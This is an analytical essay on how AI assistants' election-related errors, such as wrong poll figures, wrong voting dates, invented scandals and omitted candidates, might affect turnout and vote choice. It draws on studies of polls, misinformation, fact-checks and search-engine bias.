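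Some professionals were more careful. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, which both collect polls, noticed that the firm had not published basic information such as who ran it. They asked for details, got no reply and left the polls out. Mary Radcliffe, who leads research at FiftyPlusOne, said that the polls might have been included if the firm had given plausible answers to her questions.

An AI assistant that searched the web during those days could have found either the news reports or the databases without the poll. If it had used the news reports, it could have told voters who was ahead without naming the unknown firm behind the poll, a detail that might have made them suspicious.

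Nobody measured whether the fake poll changed any votes. It did slightly move the betting on Kalshi, a website for betting on events, where the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 cents to 65 cents within 15 minutes. Few people had been betting on the race, so a handful of them could have caused the rise. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls produced no visible change in betting. The firm's admission on 17 August came too late for anyone who had relied on the Wisconsin figures, because the primary had taken place on 11 August (Associated Press, 2026).

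### When voters discount a false poll

People are quicker to doubt a poll when they dislike the result. Kuru and colleagues (2017) found that people judged polls on policy issues as less credible when the results conflicted with their own views. Madson and Hillygus (2020) found evidence that people judged election polls in a similar way during the 2016 US campaign. Voters' forecasts show the same tendency. In German research that Meffert and Gschwend cite, voters overestimate the chances of small parties they like and underestimate those of parties they dislike.

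The supporters who might leave a candidate over a poll that makes the candidate look weak are also the ones most likely to doubt it, which protects the candidate from such errors. It doesn't protect against errors that make the candidate look strong. The Bass campaign shared a poll showing Bass 12 points ahead without finding out who had produced it. Supporters who believe such a lead may decide that it is safe to vote for a smaller candidate they like better. Loyalty also has limits. In a survey experiment, American partisans became less willing to back a candidate who was far behind.

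General scepticism about polls helps less than one might expect. *Inference from Biased Polls* describes an experiment, unrelated to elections, in which people predicted what others would do, partly from polls in which respondents had overstated their good behaviour. The predictors were reasonably sceptical of these claims, but did not focus their scepticism where it was most needed. A voter who distrusts all polls equally will discount a correct figure as much as a false one.

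Seeing other polls protects people better, but only if the sources are independent. In the German experiment, participants who knew little about politics made predictions closer to the polls if they had read more articles about those polls. The researchers treat this as greater accuracy, but all the articles repeated the same invented figures, so these participants had come to rely more on false information. Someone who checks an AI answer against three websites that copied the same poll could be misled in the same way.

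These limits are weakest in races with few public polls. Peoples and colleagues note that campaigns and groups with a stake in the result conduct many election polls, so contests such as midterm primaries may have few or no reliable independent ones. If the only independent poll is two months old, an assistant that quotes it correctly can still give the wrong impression of who can win.

Primaries also lack some of what makes general-election voters hard to sway. All the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't rely on party loyalty to choose between them or to decide which polls to doubt. Many primaries have three or more candidates, and voters who like two of them may be willing to switch. A wrong ranking could therefore move a much larger share of the people who believe it than it would in a race between two major parties. Fewer people vote in a local primary, so fewer will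 see the AI's answer, but a small lead may also be enough to win.

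## Can an error keep people from voting?

A false impression that the race is already won can make voting seem pointless, but it probably stops at most about one in a hundred of the people who believe it from voting, and several experiments found no effect. A wrong date or rule can make someone miss the vote, but only if they don't learn the correct information in time. The effect of such errors in real elections is hard to measure, and the best-known estimate, based on misleading phone calls in Canada, is probably too high.

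Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with a formula by William Riker and Peter Ordeshook. A person votes if

P × B + D > C

P is the voter's estimate of the chance that their vote will decide the election. B is the benefit of their preferred candidate winning, D is the satisfaction of voting or doing one's duty, and C is the time and effort voting takes. A false prediction of a landslide lowers P. Wrong voting instructions raise C or make voting impossible.

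Gelman (2020) argues in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* that closeness can matter even in a large election, where P is tiny, because many people vote for the good of everyone. With ten times as many voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about ten times smaller, but the result affects ten times as many people, so P × B stays about the same.

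### Do people vote less when they expect a clear result?

Turnout is higher in close elections partly because voters know the race is close, but also because campaigns work harder and people talk about the race more. An AI assistant that wrongly reports a landslide does not change the campaigning or the talk, so the useful evidence comes from studies that isolate the effect of voters' expectations.

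In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) studied 52 Swiss referendums. The last national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote, when people already have their ballots at home. In the canton of Geneva, about 90% of votes arrive by post, and officials record how many come in each day. The researchers could therefore compare turnout just before and just after each poll.

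Before the polls came out, turnout was the same whether or not the poll would show a close race. Afterward, when the trailing side's share in the poll was 7.65 points higher, turnout among people who had not yet voted rose by an extra 0.4 points on each of the next three days, or about 1.2 points in total. Political advertising in newspapers also increased after close polls, but only on the third day, too late to explain the first extra ballots.

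The average poll stood at about 62 to 38. Raising the trailing side's share by 7.65 points would make it about 54 to 46, which narrows the gap by 15.3 points. If the effect is proportional to the change in the gap and works in both directions, an answer that put the leader five points too high and the opponent five points too low would lower turnout by about 0.8 points among those who believed it.

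The figure for total turnout is less certain than the daily figures, because a close poll might have led some people to post their ballots sooner without persuading anyone else to vote. Turnout stayed higher through election day, but the overall increase was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

During the 2010 elections for governor in the United States, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed some people polls that suggested a close race and others polls that suggested a clear lead (*One in a Million*, 2020). The polls changed how close people expected the race to be, but those expectations did not affect whether they voted. A much larger experiment before the 2014 elections also found little relationship between the polls people saw and whether they voted. The researchers caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's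 beliefs.

The way researchers contact voters may explain part of the disagreement. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) notes that in earlier experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout, but sending the same kind of message on a postcard, which the recipient may never have read, did not. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reports a later test of phone messages in seven US states. Turnout was higher when the message described a type of contest as decided by few votes rather than many.

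Bursztyn and colleagues offer another explanation. Participants in the American experiments could see other polls before election day, so both groups may have expected the same result by then. This makes the experiments a poor test of whether closeness matters. But they realistically represent an AI error, because a voter who gets a wrong figure from an assistant can also see the news. The American results are probably the better guide to a governor's race with frequent polls.

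The Swiss results are more relevant where voters have few other sources of information. Before national polls began in 1998, people could judge how close a referendum would be mainly by the views of those around them. In municipalities whose votes were a good guide to the national result, turnout was about 1.7 points higher when the national vote was closer by one standard deviation, compared with 0.7 points in other municipalities. After polls began, the difference was about 2.5 points in both groups. Voters in a local race with a single poll are similarly dependent on one source.

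### Which side stays at home?

In Switzerland, close polls mostly brought out supporters of the trailing side. With an average poll, turnout was about 0.25 points higher in a municipality where that side had 20 points more support. With a close poll, the difference was about 0.5 points, and the trailing side also did better in the vote there. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that several important referendums, including some on immigration and pensions, could have gone the other way with different polls.

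If this holds elsewhere, a false landslide mostly hurts the candidate who seems to be losing. Some other experiments support this, finding that a bigger lead makes the leader's supporters more likely to vote. Westwood and colleagues suspect the opposite happened in 2016, when Hillary Clinton's supporters may have been too confident of victory to vote. But their own turnout experiment, described below, found no difference between the side that was ahead and the side that was behind.

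### Why an 80% chance of winning looks like a landslide

Forecasting websites combine polls to estimate each candidate's chance of winning as a percentage. If an AI assistant repeats that percentage, a voter may mistake it for the candidate's share of the vote, and the assistant could make the same mistake.

Suppose Ruiz and Hart are the only candidates, and a forecast has Ruiz winning by 54% to 46%. Ruiz loses only if the forecast overstates Ruiz's share by at least four points. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.75 points, four points is 0.84 standard deviations, and an error that large in Hart's favour happens about one time in five. Ruiz therefore has about an 80% chance of winning. The same race looks much less close when it is described as 80 to 20 instead of 54 to 46.

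When polls are more precise, an even smaller lead gives a candidate a high chance of winning. Gelman points out that a candidate polling at 52%, with a standard error of two points, has an 84% chance of winning, although news reports used to call such a poll a "statistical dead heat".

Westwood and colleagues tested how people read election forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average, while those who read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, expected 64.6%. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave nearly the same percentage when asked to estimate the candidate's vote share.

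In October 2022, a forecast by Yang, Cai and colleagues in *Swaying the Public?* gave Brian Kemp a 73% chance of becoming governor of Georgia. The most likely single outcome in their model was Kemp winning 51% to 52% of the vote. If an assistant summarised the forecast as "Kemp 73%, Abrams 27%", many readers would take those figures for vote shares and expect a far bigger win.

Whether such a misreading keeps people at home is disputed. In the Senate experiment, about 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Because saying so takes no effort, Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 people started with $15 and played five rounds as a member of one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances. Each player then won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw an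 invented forecast. When the forecast put a team's chance of winning 20 percentage points above or below 50%, voting fell by 3.4 points, and at 40 points above or below, it fell by 6.9. The predicted vote share had no detectable effect.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. For each point further from 50%, estimated voting fell by 0.17 points when the number was a chance of winning and by a similar 0.13 points when it was a vote share. The vote-share estimate is very imprecise because the vote shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

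The game also leaves out most of the reasons people vote. Players had no stake in their team beyond a few dollars and no civic duty to vote for it. The Swiss evidence implies a much smaller effect than the game does. People who saw the 87% chance expected the leader to get about eight points more of the vote than people who saw the vote share expected. In Geneva, a difference of that size in the poll was associated with a difference of about 1.3 points in turnout, while the game implies about six.

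Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, whose work Gelman reviews, found the same misreading during the 2016 campaign. People who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. In four studies with 854 people in total, this had no significant effect on whether they intended to vote. Gelman thinks the data are too noisy to rule out an effect that could matter in a close election.

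Urminsky also objects that the misreading is largest when one candidate is far ahead, when changing the winner would take an enormous number of lost votes. In a nearly even race, the chance of winning and the vote share are both close to 50%, so confusing them does little harm. The risk is greatest between these extremes, when a lead of two to four points in the polls means a 70 or 80% chance of winning.

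Forecasts might even encourage people to take part. Yang and colleagues showed their forecasts to 1,327 people in 15 states during the 2022 midterms and found that the forecasts slightly raised people's intention to participate. The charts showed the range of possible results, which may have made the outcome seem more open than a percentage alone would.

These studies suggest that a false report of a landslide lowers turnout by between zero and about one percentage point among the people who believe it. The effect is probably in the lower half of that range for well-covered races, and in the upper half when a race has few other polls or when the AI's answer confuses a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote.

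### Wrong directions in Canada and Los Angeles

After Canada's 2011 federal election, voters complained about phone calls that had given them false information about their polling places in the days before the vote, according to VoxEU's *Misinformation and elections*. *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (Cornwall and Kessler, 2012) estimated the calls' effect on turnout using results from individual polling stations in 2008 and 2011.

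They reasoned that if the calls had targeted opposition supporters, turnout should have fallen most at polling stations where the opposition had been strong. Turnout did fall at those stations, but it did so all over the country. The fall was steeper in the 27 ridings, or electoral districts, where people had reported calls, and Kessler attributed the extra fall to the calls. *Study: robocalls may have affected election results* (Postmedia News, 2012) gave Kessler's estimate as 1,000 to 2,500 votes in an average riding, or about three percentage points. An average riding had nearly 80,000 registered voters, so three points is near the top of that range, and 1,000 votes is little more than one point.

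The study's main weakness, as *Effect of robocalls* (2012) points out, is that it relied on complaints about calls rather than records of the calls. People may have complained more in ridings with bitter campaigns, and the bitterness could have kept some of them from voting. Some of the complaints were also about harassing calls made in a candidate's name that gave no false directions.

The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. The three-point drop is in the turnout of a whole riding, so if one voter in five had received a call, the calls would have had to keep 15 of every 100 recipients from voting. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote* (2013) reports that the Federal Court let the disputed results stand because the voters who brought the case could not prove all three things the law required.

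Better evidence on how the difficulty of finding a polling place affects turnout comes from Los Angeles County, though nobody there was misled. Officials merged many precincts before California's 2003 vote on recalling its governor, so some people had to vote somewhere new while others kept their old polling place. In *Turning Out to Vote* (2011), Henry Brady and John McNulty compared the two groups. Changing people's polling place lowered voting at polling places by 3.03 percentage points and raised postal voting by 1.18 points, so turnout fell by 1.85 points overall.

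Part of that loss came from longer journeys, which an AI error about the address would not cause for someone who already knew where to vote. But voters in Los Angeles could find the correct address in their official election mail, while a person who believes a wrong answer first has to discover the mistake. The recall was also unusually prominent, and its voters were highly motivated. The loss of about two points is therefore a rough guide to the effect of having to look for a new polling place, not an estimate of the effect of false directions.

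### An experiment with a cancelled election

In *Keeping Out the Vote*, Barton (2012) held a mock election at a Virginia university to avoid deceiving voters in a real one. It took place on the day of the state's 2009 election for governor. The 380 students who registered could vote online, and everyone who voted entered a draw for $1,000. Early on election day, some registered students received an email from an unfamiliar address with the subject line "Election Cancelled". Others had received a warning about voter suppression a week earlier that gave the correct date and time of the election.

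| Group (95 students each) | Voted |
|---|---|
| No message | 11.6% |
| False cancellation | 6.3% |
| Warning only | 12.6% |
| Warning, then false cancellation | 11.6% |

The false message appears to have cut turnout almost in half, but the percentages represent only 11 and 6 students. Barton acknowledges that a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The effect seemed to come from students who were not taking politics-related degrees, and there was no clear difference among those who were.

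The setting probably made the students easier to mislead than real voters. They had heard about the mock election mainly from its organisers, and no newspaper, party or relative was likely to tell them it was still on. But an AI assistant's answer may be more convincing than an email from a stranger, because the voter asked for it.

### What catches a wrong date

It is hard to stay wrong about the date of a major election for long, because news reports, friends and campaigns keep mentioning it. Official mail can also correct a mistake that has already spread. In Kentucky, a party once accidentally sent its own supporters the wrong polling places. Barton reports that postcards from county clerks, which tell every registered voter when and where to vote, helped prevent damage.

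Telling voters a date that is a day too late does more harm than telling them one that is a day too early. A voter who goes a day early finds the polling station closed and can come back, but one who relies on the later date, as Meta's chatbot twice suggested for the 2026 midterms, learns of the mistake after voting has ended. Neither error affects people who have already voted by post. In Geneva, where only 5.7% of voters go to a polling station on election Sunday, a wrong election day would do little harm, but a wrong deadline for posting the ballot could do a lot.

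Voters have fewer safeguards against errors about deadlines and identification rules than against errors about the election date. These rules differ between places, change between elections and get less news coverage. A poll worker can send someone home to fetch an identity card, but nobcan reopen registration. Some rules may apply to only a few people, such as Arizonans who have to fix a problem with the signature on their ballot, so a voter's friends are unlikely to know them. The June 2026 tests showed that AI assistants get such rules wrong. A false claim that voters need a document can also go uncorrected, because someone who stays at home never hears the correct rule from a poll worker.

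### Lost votes and lost elections

A wrong election date can keep a committed supporter from voting as easily as an indifferent one, while a false report that one candidate is far ahead mostly affects people who were already unsure whether to vote. Most of the French voters who would otherwise have voted still did so even when they knew the exit poll results.

Suppose 1,000 people who plan to vote on election day believe an AI answer that puts the election one day late. If 95% of them learn the right date in time, the other 50 miss their chance to vote. The 95% is invented, but the example shows that a wrong date can keep many people from voting even when most find out. If the same 1,000 people wrongly believed that one side was winning by a landslide, the Swiss evidence suggests that about eight would stay at home.

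The wrong date may still affect the result less than the false landslide, even though it keeps more people from voting. If the 1,000 people favour Ruiz over Hart by 52% to 48%, the 50 lost votes are 26 for Ruiz and 24 for Hart, and Ruiz's lead shrinks by two. If all eight people discouraged by the false landslide support the candidate reported to be behind, that candidate loses eight votes and the opponent loses none. The wrong date has the larger effect when the people who receive it strongly favour one candidate. If they prefer Ruiz by 70% to 30%, for instance because the error appears only in Spanish answers, Ruiz loses 35 votes and Hart loses 15, a net loss of 20 for Ruiz.

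## What do false or missing facts about a candidate do?

A false claim about a well-known candidate probably changes very few votes in a general election, because most voters follow their party and already know a lot about the candidate. The same claim about an unfamiliar candidate can do lasting harm, even if voters later learn that it is false. When an AI assistant leaves someone off a list of candidates, the omission mostly hurts new and minor candidates. Such omissions will rarely change who wins, but the candidates who lose votes this way seldom gain any back from other errors.

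### Invented scandals

The experiments closest to an invented scandal are in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the answers of 437 Americans in one online experiment and 517 in another. Participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. For a third of the candidates, one post accused the candidate of misconduct and the next refuted the accusation. For another third, a post made an accusation that was not refuted. The remaining candidates had only neutral posts.

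Participants gave lower ratings to candidates whom the second post had cleared than to candidates whom nobody had accused. The average gap was 0.56 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.50 in the other. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 70% of participants rated the cleared candidates lower, compared with 50% if the accusation had no lasting effect. Half an hour later the gap had shrunk to 0.27 standard deviations, and by the same estimate about 61% of participants rated the cleared candidates lower. The gap was still 0.27 among the 402 people who returned two days later.

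The damage extended to hypothetical votes. Participants choosing between a cleared candidate and one who had never been accused picked the cleared candidate less often, both on the same day and two days later.

An AI assistant that invents a scandal usually doesn't refute it afterward, so the candidates with unanswered accusations are the better comparison. Their ratings fell by about 1.3 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for the candidates who were cleared.

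Forgetting the refutation does not explain the remaining harm, because Cohen and colleagues still found lower ratings when they counted only the candidates whose posts a participant had remembered correctly. Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) reports a similar result from three experiments, in which negative information still affected attitudes even when a correction followed immediately.

Thorson's earlier dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways this can happen. The accusation may provoke a stronger feeling than the correction does. Or the voter may accept that the claim is false but reason that a candidate who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. This reasoning was more common when the claim fitted the voter's political views.

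Assistants invent scandals most often when the question assumes one, and many people who ask why a politician is corrupt were not going to vote for that politician anyway. This limits how many votes a candidate can lose to an invented scandal. The risk is greater when a voter has heard a rumour about a candidate they like and asks whether it is true.

Research on corrected accusations is mixed. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments about people outside politics in which a retraction undid all the damage, and others in which people overcorrected. In their own study, the candidates had almost no party labels, so participants knew only what was in the biographies and posts. A voter choosing between two unknown candidates for county judge is in a similar position, but a voter choosing a president is not.

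The lasting effect on immediate ratings was larger among younger people, people who knew less about digital media and people who said they relied on intuition. Political orientation made no difference. Younger adults also use chatbots for election information more than older adults do, so the people most likely to see an invented scandal may be somewhat more vulnerable to it.

### False claims about famous politicians

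False claims have much less effect on how people feel about politicians they already know. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 US presidential campaign. They tested 21 false stories that had spread widely online, including Facebook posts, videos and fake news articles. For each story, participants saw either nothing, the story alone, or the story followed by a PolitiFact fact-check.

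Seeing a false story raised belief in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and a fact-check then lowered belief by 10.5 points. But neither the stories nor the fact-checks changed people's ratings of the politicians and organisations involved by as much as a quarter of a point out of 100.

A shift that small would change almost no votes. If a false story lowered everyone's rating of one candidate by a quarter of a point, only voters who had preferred that candidate by less than a quarter of a point would switch. That would be one voter in 400 if the gaps between people's ratings of the two candidates were spread evenly, from 50 points in favour of one to 50 points in favour of the other. Fewer would switch in a polarised election, where few people rate the candidates almost equally.

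The stories had been online for an average of 13 days before they appeared in the experiments, so some participants had probably heard them already. A claim invented by an AI assistant would be new to the voter. Coppock and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which misinformation changed how people said they would vote without changing their feelings about the parties, so ratings may not capture the full effect.

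The experiments also don't show how long the effect of an uncorrected falsehood lasts. The researchers thought it would be unethical to leave participants misinformed, so they told everyone the truth at the end of the first survey. Voters who get a false answer from an assistant get no such correction. PolitiFact could check these 21 stories because they were public and popular, but an invented scandal in a private chat may never reach a journalist or the candidate.

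### Why correcting a fact may not change a vote

Several experiments tested whether people change their view of a politician after learning that the politician said something false. They are only indirect evidence on AI errors, because they did not test false statements about the politician. They are useful because they measure beliefs and political support separately.

*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,480 people living in five French regions where the far right was strong. The survey took place in March 2017, during the presidential campaign. The researchers divided the participants at random into four equal groups. One group read misleading statements about immigration by the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen. Another read official figures on the same subjects. A third read the statements and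 then the figures, and the fourth read neither.

Le Pen's statements raised the share of people who said they were likely to vote for her by five percentage points. Adding the official figures did not change this gain. In both cases, about 8 of every 100 people who would not otherwise have supported Le Pen said they would.

Most people who saw the official figures learned them, whether or not they had also read Le Pen's statements, and they trusted them more than Le Pen's. The correction also made some of Le Pen's conclusions less persuasive. The share of people who thought refugees came for economic reasons rose by 13 points after the statements alone, but by only 7 points when the official figures followed.

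Barrera and colleagues think the lasting gain came mainly from both texts drawing attention to immigration, Le Pen's central issue. The official figures alone did not reduce support for Le Pen, and they raised it by five points among people who had initially overestimated unemployment among immigrants.

An AI answer could have the same effect if a voter asks about a candidate's record and the answer wrongly describes a vote on immigration. Correcting the error may leave the voter thinking more about immigration than before. A correct answer about immigration could do this too, so not all of the effect comes from the error. Le Pen's statements were also polished political arguments, unlike an ordinary factual mistake.

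The effect in an actual election would probably be smaller than five points. People stated their intentions immediately after reading, and Barrera and colleagues expect the effect to fade. They also note that experiments generally change stated intentions more than actual votes.

In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues also found that correcting Americans' beliefs in 2016 did little to change their support for a candidate. On 30 September, they gave an article to 1,203 people from a survey company and 2,983 from an online labour market. Some people read about Donald Trump's claims that crime was rising, with or without a correction based on FBI statistics, and others read about birdwatching. In some versions, Trump's campaign chairman disputed the correction.

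The correction made even Trump's supporters more accurate about crime. In the survey company's sample, their average belief was 4.17 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a larger perceived increase in crime. It fell to 3.31 among those who read the correction, and to about 3.6 when the campaign chairman disputed it. Yet they did not rate Trump significantly lower. A second experiment, with 1,546 people recruited to watch a presidential debate, corrected a claim about jobs that Trump had made that night. Again, beliefs became more accurate, but attitudes to Trump did not measurably change.

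The 2016 results are too imprecise to rule out a small loss of support. In the larger sample, the correction lowered Trump's rating among supporters by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.25. But the 2020 experiments, which had far more participants, also found almost no effect on ratings.

The effect of a correction can also fade. After fact-checks in the 2020 experiments, about two-thirds of the improvement remained a week later and half after more than two weeks. In Britain, *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested a fact-check of a claim about EU immigration from the 2017 election campaign. The fact-check corrected people's beliefs, but the effect did not last.

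Many voters who believe an AI's false detail about their candidate will vote for that candidate anyway. But if the error does reduce support for the candidate, a later correction may not restore it.

### What one more fact can do in a general election

Field experiments during real campaigns give a more direct estimate of how many votes a piece of information can change. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined the results of 40 experiments in which American voters chosen more or less at random received letters, phone calls, visits or advertising from a campaign. They added nine experiments of their own, mostly on door-to-door canvassing by a labour organisation. The researchers usually asked people afterwards how they had voted or intended to vote.

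The table gives the averages from the existing experiments, as they appeared in a draft from July 2017.

| Type of contest and timing | Average gain for the campaign's side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 points | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 points | −2.52 to 1.35 |
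| Primary election | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

In the last two months before a general election, contact from a campaign persuaded about one voter in 800. The data allow for a rate as high as about one in 175. The new experiments also found an average effect of zero, even though canvassers spoke to voters in person about the candidates' records and the issue each voter cared about most.

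Kalla and Broockman give two reasons. By the end of a campaign, voters have already heard most of what they want to know about the candidates. Party labels are also a strong guide, because most voters now agree with their party on the issues they have opinions about. So learning a candidate's position usually gives them another reason to vote as they already would.

This suggests that a misstated position in a well-known race can have only a small effect. Campaigns choose facts they expect to win votes and send them to people they think they can persuade. Nobody chooses an AI error for its effect, and it can reach anyone who asks. If the best facts professionals can find move one voter in 800, a random mistake about a candidate's tax policy should not move many more.

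The limit is less certain for invented scandals. A made-up bribery case is new to voters, while campaign messages mostly repeat things they could have heard elsewhere. People may also dismiss a leaflet because they know who paid for it, but they chose to ask the assistant and mostly trust its answers. The averages also include people who didn't believe the message they received, so any effect among those who did must be larger than the average.

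False claims about a candidate's positions could matter more when those positions are very unpopular. Rogers and Nickerson ran one of the few mail experiments with a clear effect in a general election, which moved the vote by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. Kalla and Broockman explain that such campaigns first identified voters who were torn between the parties, then told them about a candidate's unusually unpopular position. An assistant that wrongly attributed such a position to a candidate could have a similar effect on voters like these. But most people who saw the answer would not be such voters, because no campaign would have selected them.

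Like campaign persuasion, neutral information has had little effect on votes. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, by Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), describes a project that planned seven randomised trials in six countries. Independent teams gave voters information about how well their representatives had performed. In Uganda, for example, voters received text messages about the quality of local government. The teams agreed on a common design in advance, which made it harder to publish only the trials that found an effect. Overall, Dunning and colleagues found no evidence that typical campaigns of this kind affect how people vote.

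Like an AI answer, the information in these trials came from a source that was not asking for votes. But it was correct, and it may have told some voters what they already suspected. An average effect near zero could also hide larger effects on people who learned something surprising. Exploratory analyses suggested that information might have a larger effect under some conditions, but such analyses can easily pick up chance patterns.

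### Contests where facts matter more

Primaries, ballot measures and non-partisan local races lack the party labels that make general-election voters hard to persuade. In the campaign experiments, contact changed votes on ballot measures by about three points, and the interval clearly excludes zero. Ballot measures have no candidates, so this result is evidence about the missing party label more than about candidates' scandals or positions.

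The evidence from primaries is weaker than the average of 4.5 points suggests. Kalla and Broockman describe the effect as significant, but its confidence interval includes zero. The average comes from only seven estimates, one of which is 42 points with a margin of error of 37. The two most precise estimates are 0.4 points for automated phone calls and 1.4 points for mail. Weighting all seven by precision alone would give an average of about 1.2 points, which is still much more than the 0.13 points for general elections.

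Voters also know less about the candidates in these contests. One false claim about a senator adds little for someone who has read fifty articles about that person, but an AI answer may be all a voter ever reads about a school board candidate. The experiments with fictional candidates show what an error can do in that situation.

A false claim about a candidate probably loses them between zero and one vote in a hundred among people who believe it in a well-covered general election, likely nearer zero. In a primary or non-partisan race, one to five in a hundred is more plausible, and an unanswered accusation of corruption against an unknown candidate could easily lose them more than five. These ranges are judgements based on experiments with campaign messages and politicians' statements, because none of the experiments had an AI assistant give the false claim.

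Errors about candidates do not necessarily cancel out, because each one is about a particular person and assistants sometimes repeat the same mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that, during the 2024 German state elections, models confused candidates with other people of the same name and made up plausible stories from very little information. Repeated confusion of this kind would hurt a candidate who shares a name with a convicted fraudster, but not an opponent with a rare name.

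### Candidates left off the list

Unlike a false claim, an omission doesn't give voters a reason to dislike the missing candidate. The candidate loses a vote only if the voter would have chosen them after reading a complete answer and doesn't find out about them some other way. Committed supporters will still vote for the candidate because they already know the name and will look for it on the ballot.

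In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United describes a typical AI answer that names the Republican and the Democrat but not the third-party candidates. The voter then thinks only two people are running. The ballot lists the others, but voters often see it too late to learn what those candidates stand for.

Research on name recognition suggests that simply being mentioned might help a candidate. In *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*, Kam and Zechmeister (2013) flashed a candidate's name on a screen too briefly for participants to notice it. This increased support for the candidate, apparently because people took a familiar name as a sign that the candidate could win. An AI answer that lists only some candidates gives those candidates this advantage and also describes their views.

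The comparison is limited because participants in the laboratory had little else to go on, while voters in a prominent race will see every serious candidate's name many times. The experiments also tested the benefit of being seen, which may not equal the harm of being left out. For example, a voter who assumes the list is complete might conclude that a missing candidate has no chance.

Studies of ballot order show how much a small difference in attention can matter in real elections. California orders names on the ballot by a random draw of letters. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, compared the state's results from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first helped only minor-party candidates and candidates for non-partisan offices. In primaries, it gained major-party candidates one to three percentage points.

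Ballot order affects every voter who uses the ballot, but an AI's omission of a candidate affects only those who ask the AI and rely on its answer. For them, an omission could do more harm than a low position on the ballot, because the candidate's name is missing from the answer. The California results are therefore better evidence of where omissions matter than of how much they matter. Omissions matter in the same contests as ballot order, those where voters have little else to guide them.

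The total effect is likely to be small. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a non-partisan race and 800 of them ask an assistant who is running. Half get a list that leaves out Lind, a candidate who filed late. Of those 400 people, 40 would vote for Lind if they knew Lind was running, and half of the 40 find out elsewhere. Lind loses the other 20 votes, or 0.2 percentage points.

Those 20 votes go to other candidates. If 12 go to Ruiz and 8 to Hart, Ruiz gains only four votes on Hart. Leaving out a candidate with no chance of winning can therefore change the winner only when the race is extremely close, or when nearly all of the missing candidate's voters share the same second choice. If Lind is competing for a place in a run-off, Lind loses 20 votes relative to the rival for that place, and more if any of the 20 go to that rival.

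Errors that leave candidates out consistently favour incumbents, because outdated lists omit late entrants. New parties have a similar problem even when they are not small. During the 2024 German state elections, AlgorithmWatch found that models invented names for the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, a party founded that year. In its safeguards test, Microsoft's Copilot blocked about 80% of questions about election procedures, but sometimes as few as 2% of questions about parties or candidates. This left candidates on whom the models had little information with the least protection against false answers.

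## Do biased search results and single answers shift votes?

Search results that favour one candidate can change how undecided people say they would vote, and so can a single biased answer. In experiments with foreign candidates whom participants barely knew, the favoured candidate usually gained about 20 percentage points. When participants knew the candidates well, the gain from one search was about four to six points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group, which gave people deliberately one-sided information and asked minutes later how they would vote. The experiments suggest that people who know little about the candidates will trust a single answer, but they do not show that accidental errors change many election results, because such errors may not all favour the same side.

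### Five experiments with a mock search engine

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson named this influence the search engine manipulation effect. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) reports their five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Epstein later reprinted the paper in his US Senate testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023).

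Participants first read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and chose one. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked and worked like Google. It offered 30 real search results on five pages. Afterwards, participants rated the candidates and chose one again.

All participants could open the same 30 web pages, listed in different orders. One group saw the pages most favourable to the first candidate at the top and those most favourable to the opponent at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The order matters because people mostly read what comes first. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks that Epstein and Robertson cite, 91.5% were on the first page of results and 32.5% were on the first result.

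The first four experiments took place in the United States but used Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. Epstein and Robertson chose that election so that participants would have no existing preference. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 in the three laboratory experiments and 1.9 in a larger online one.

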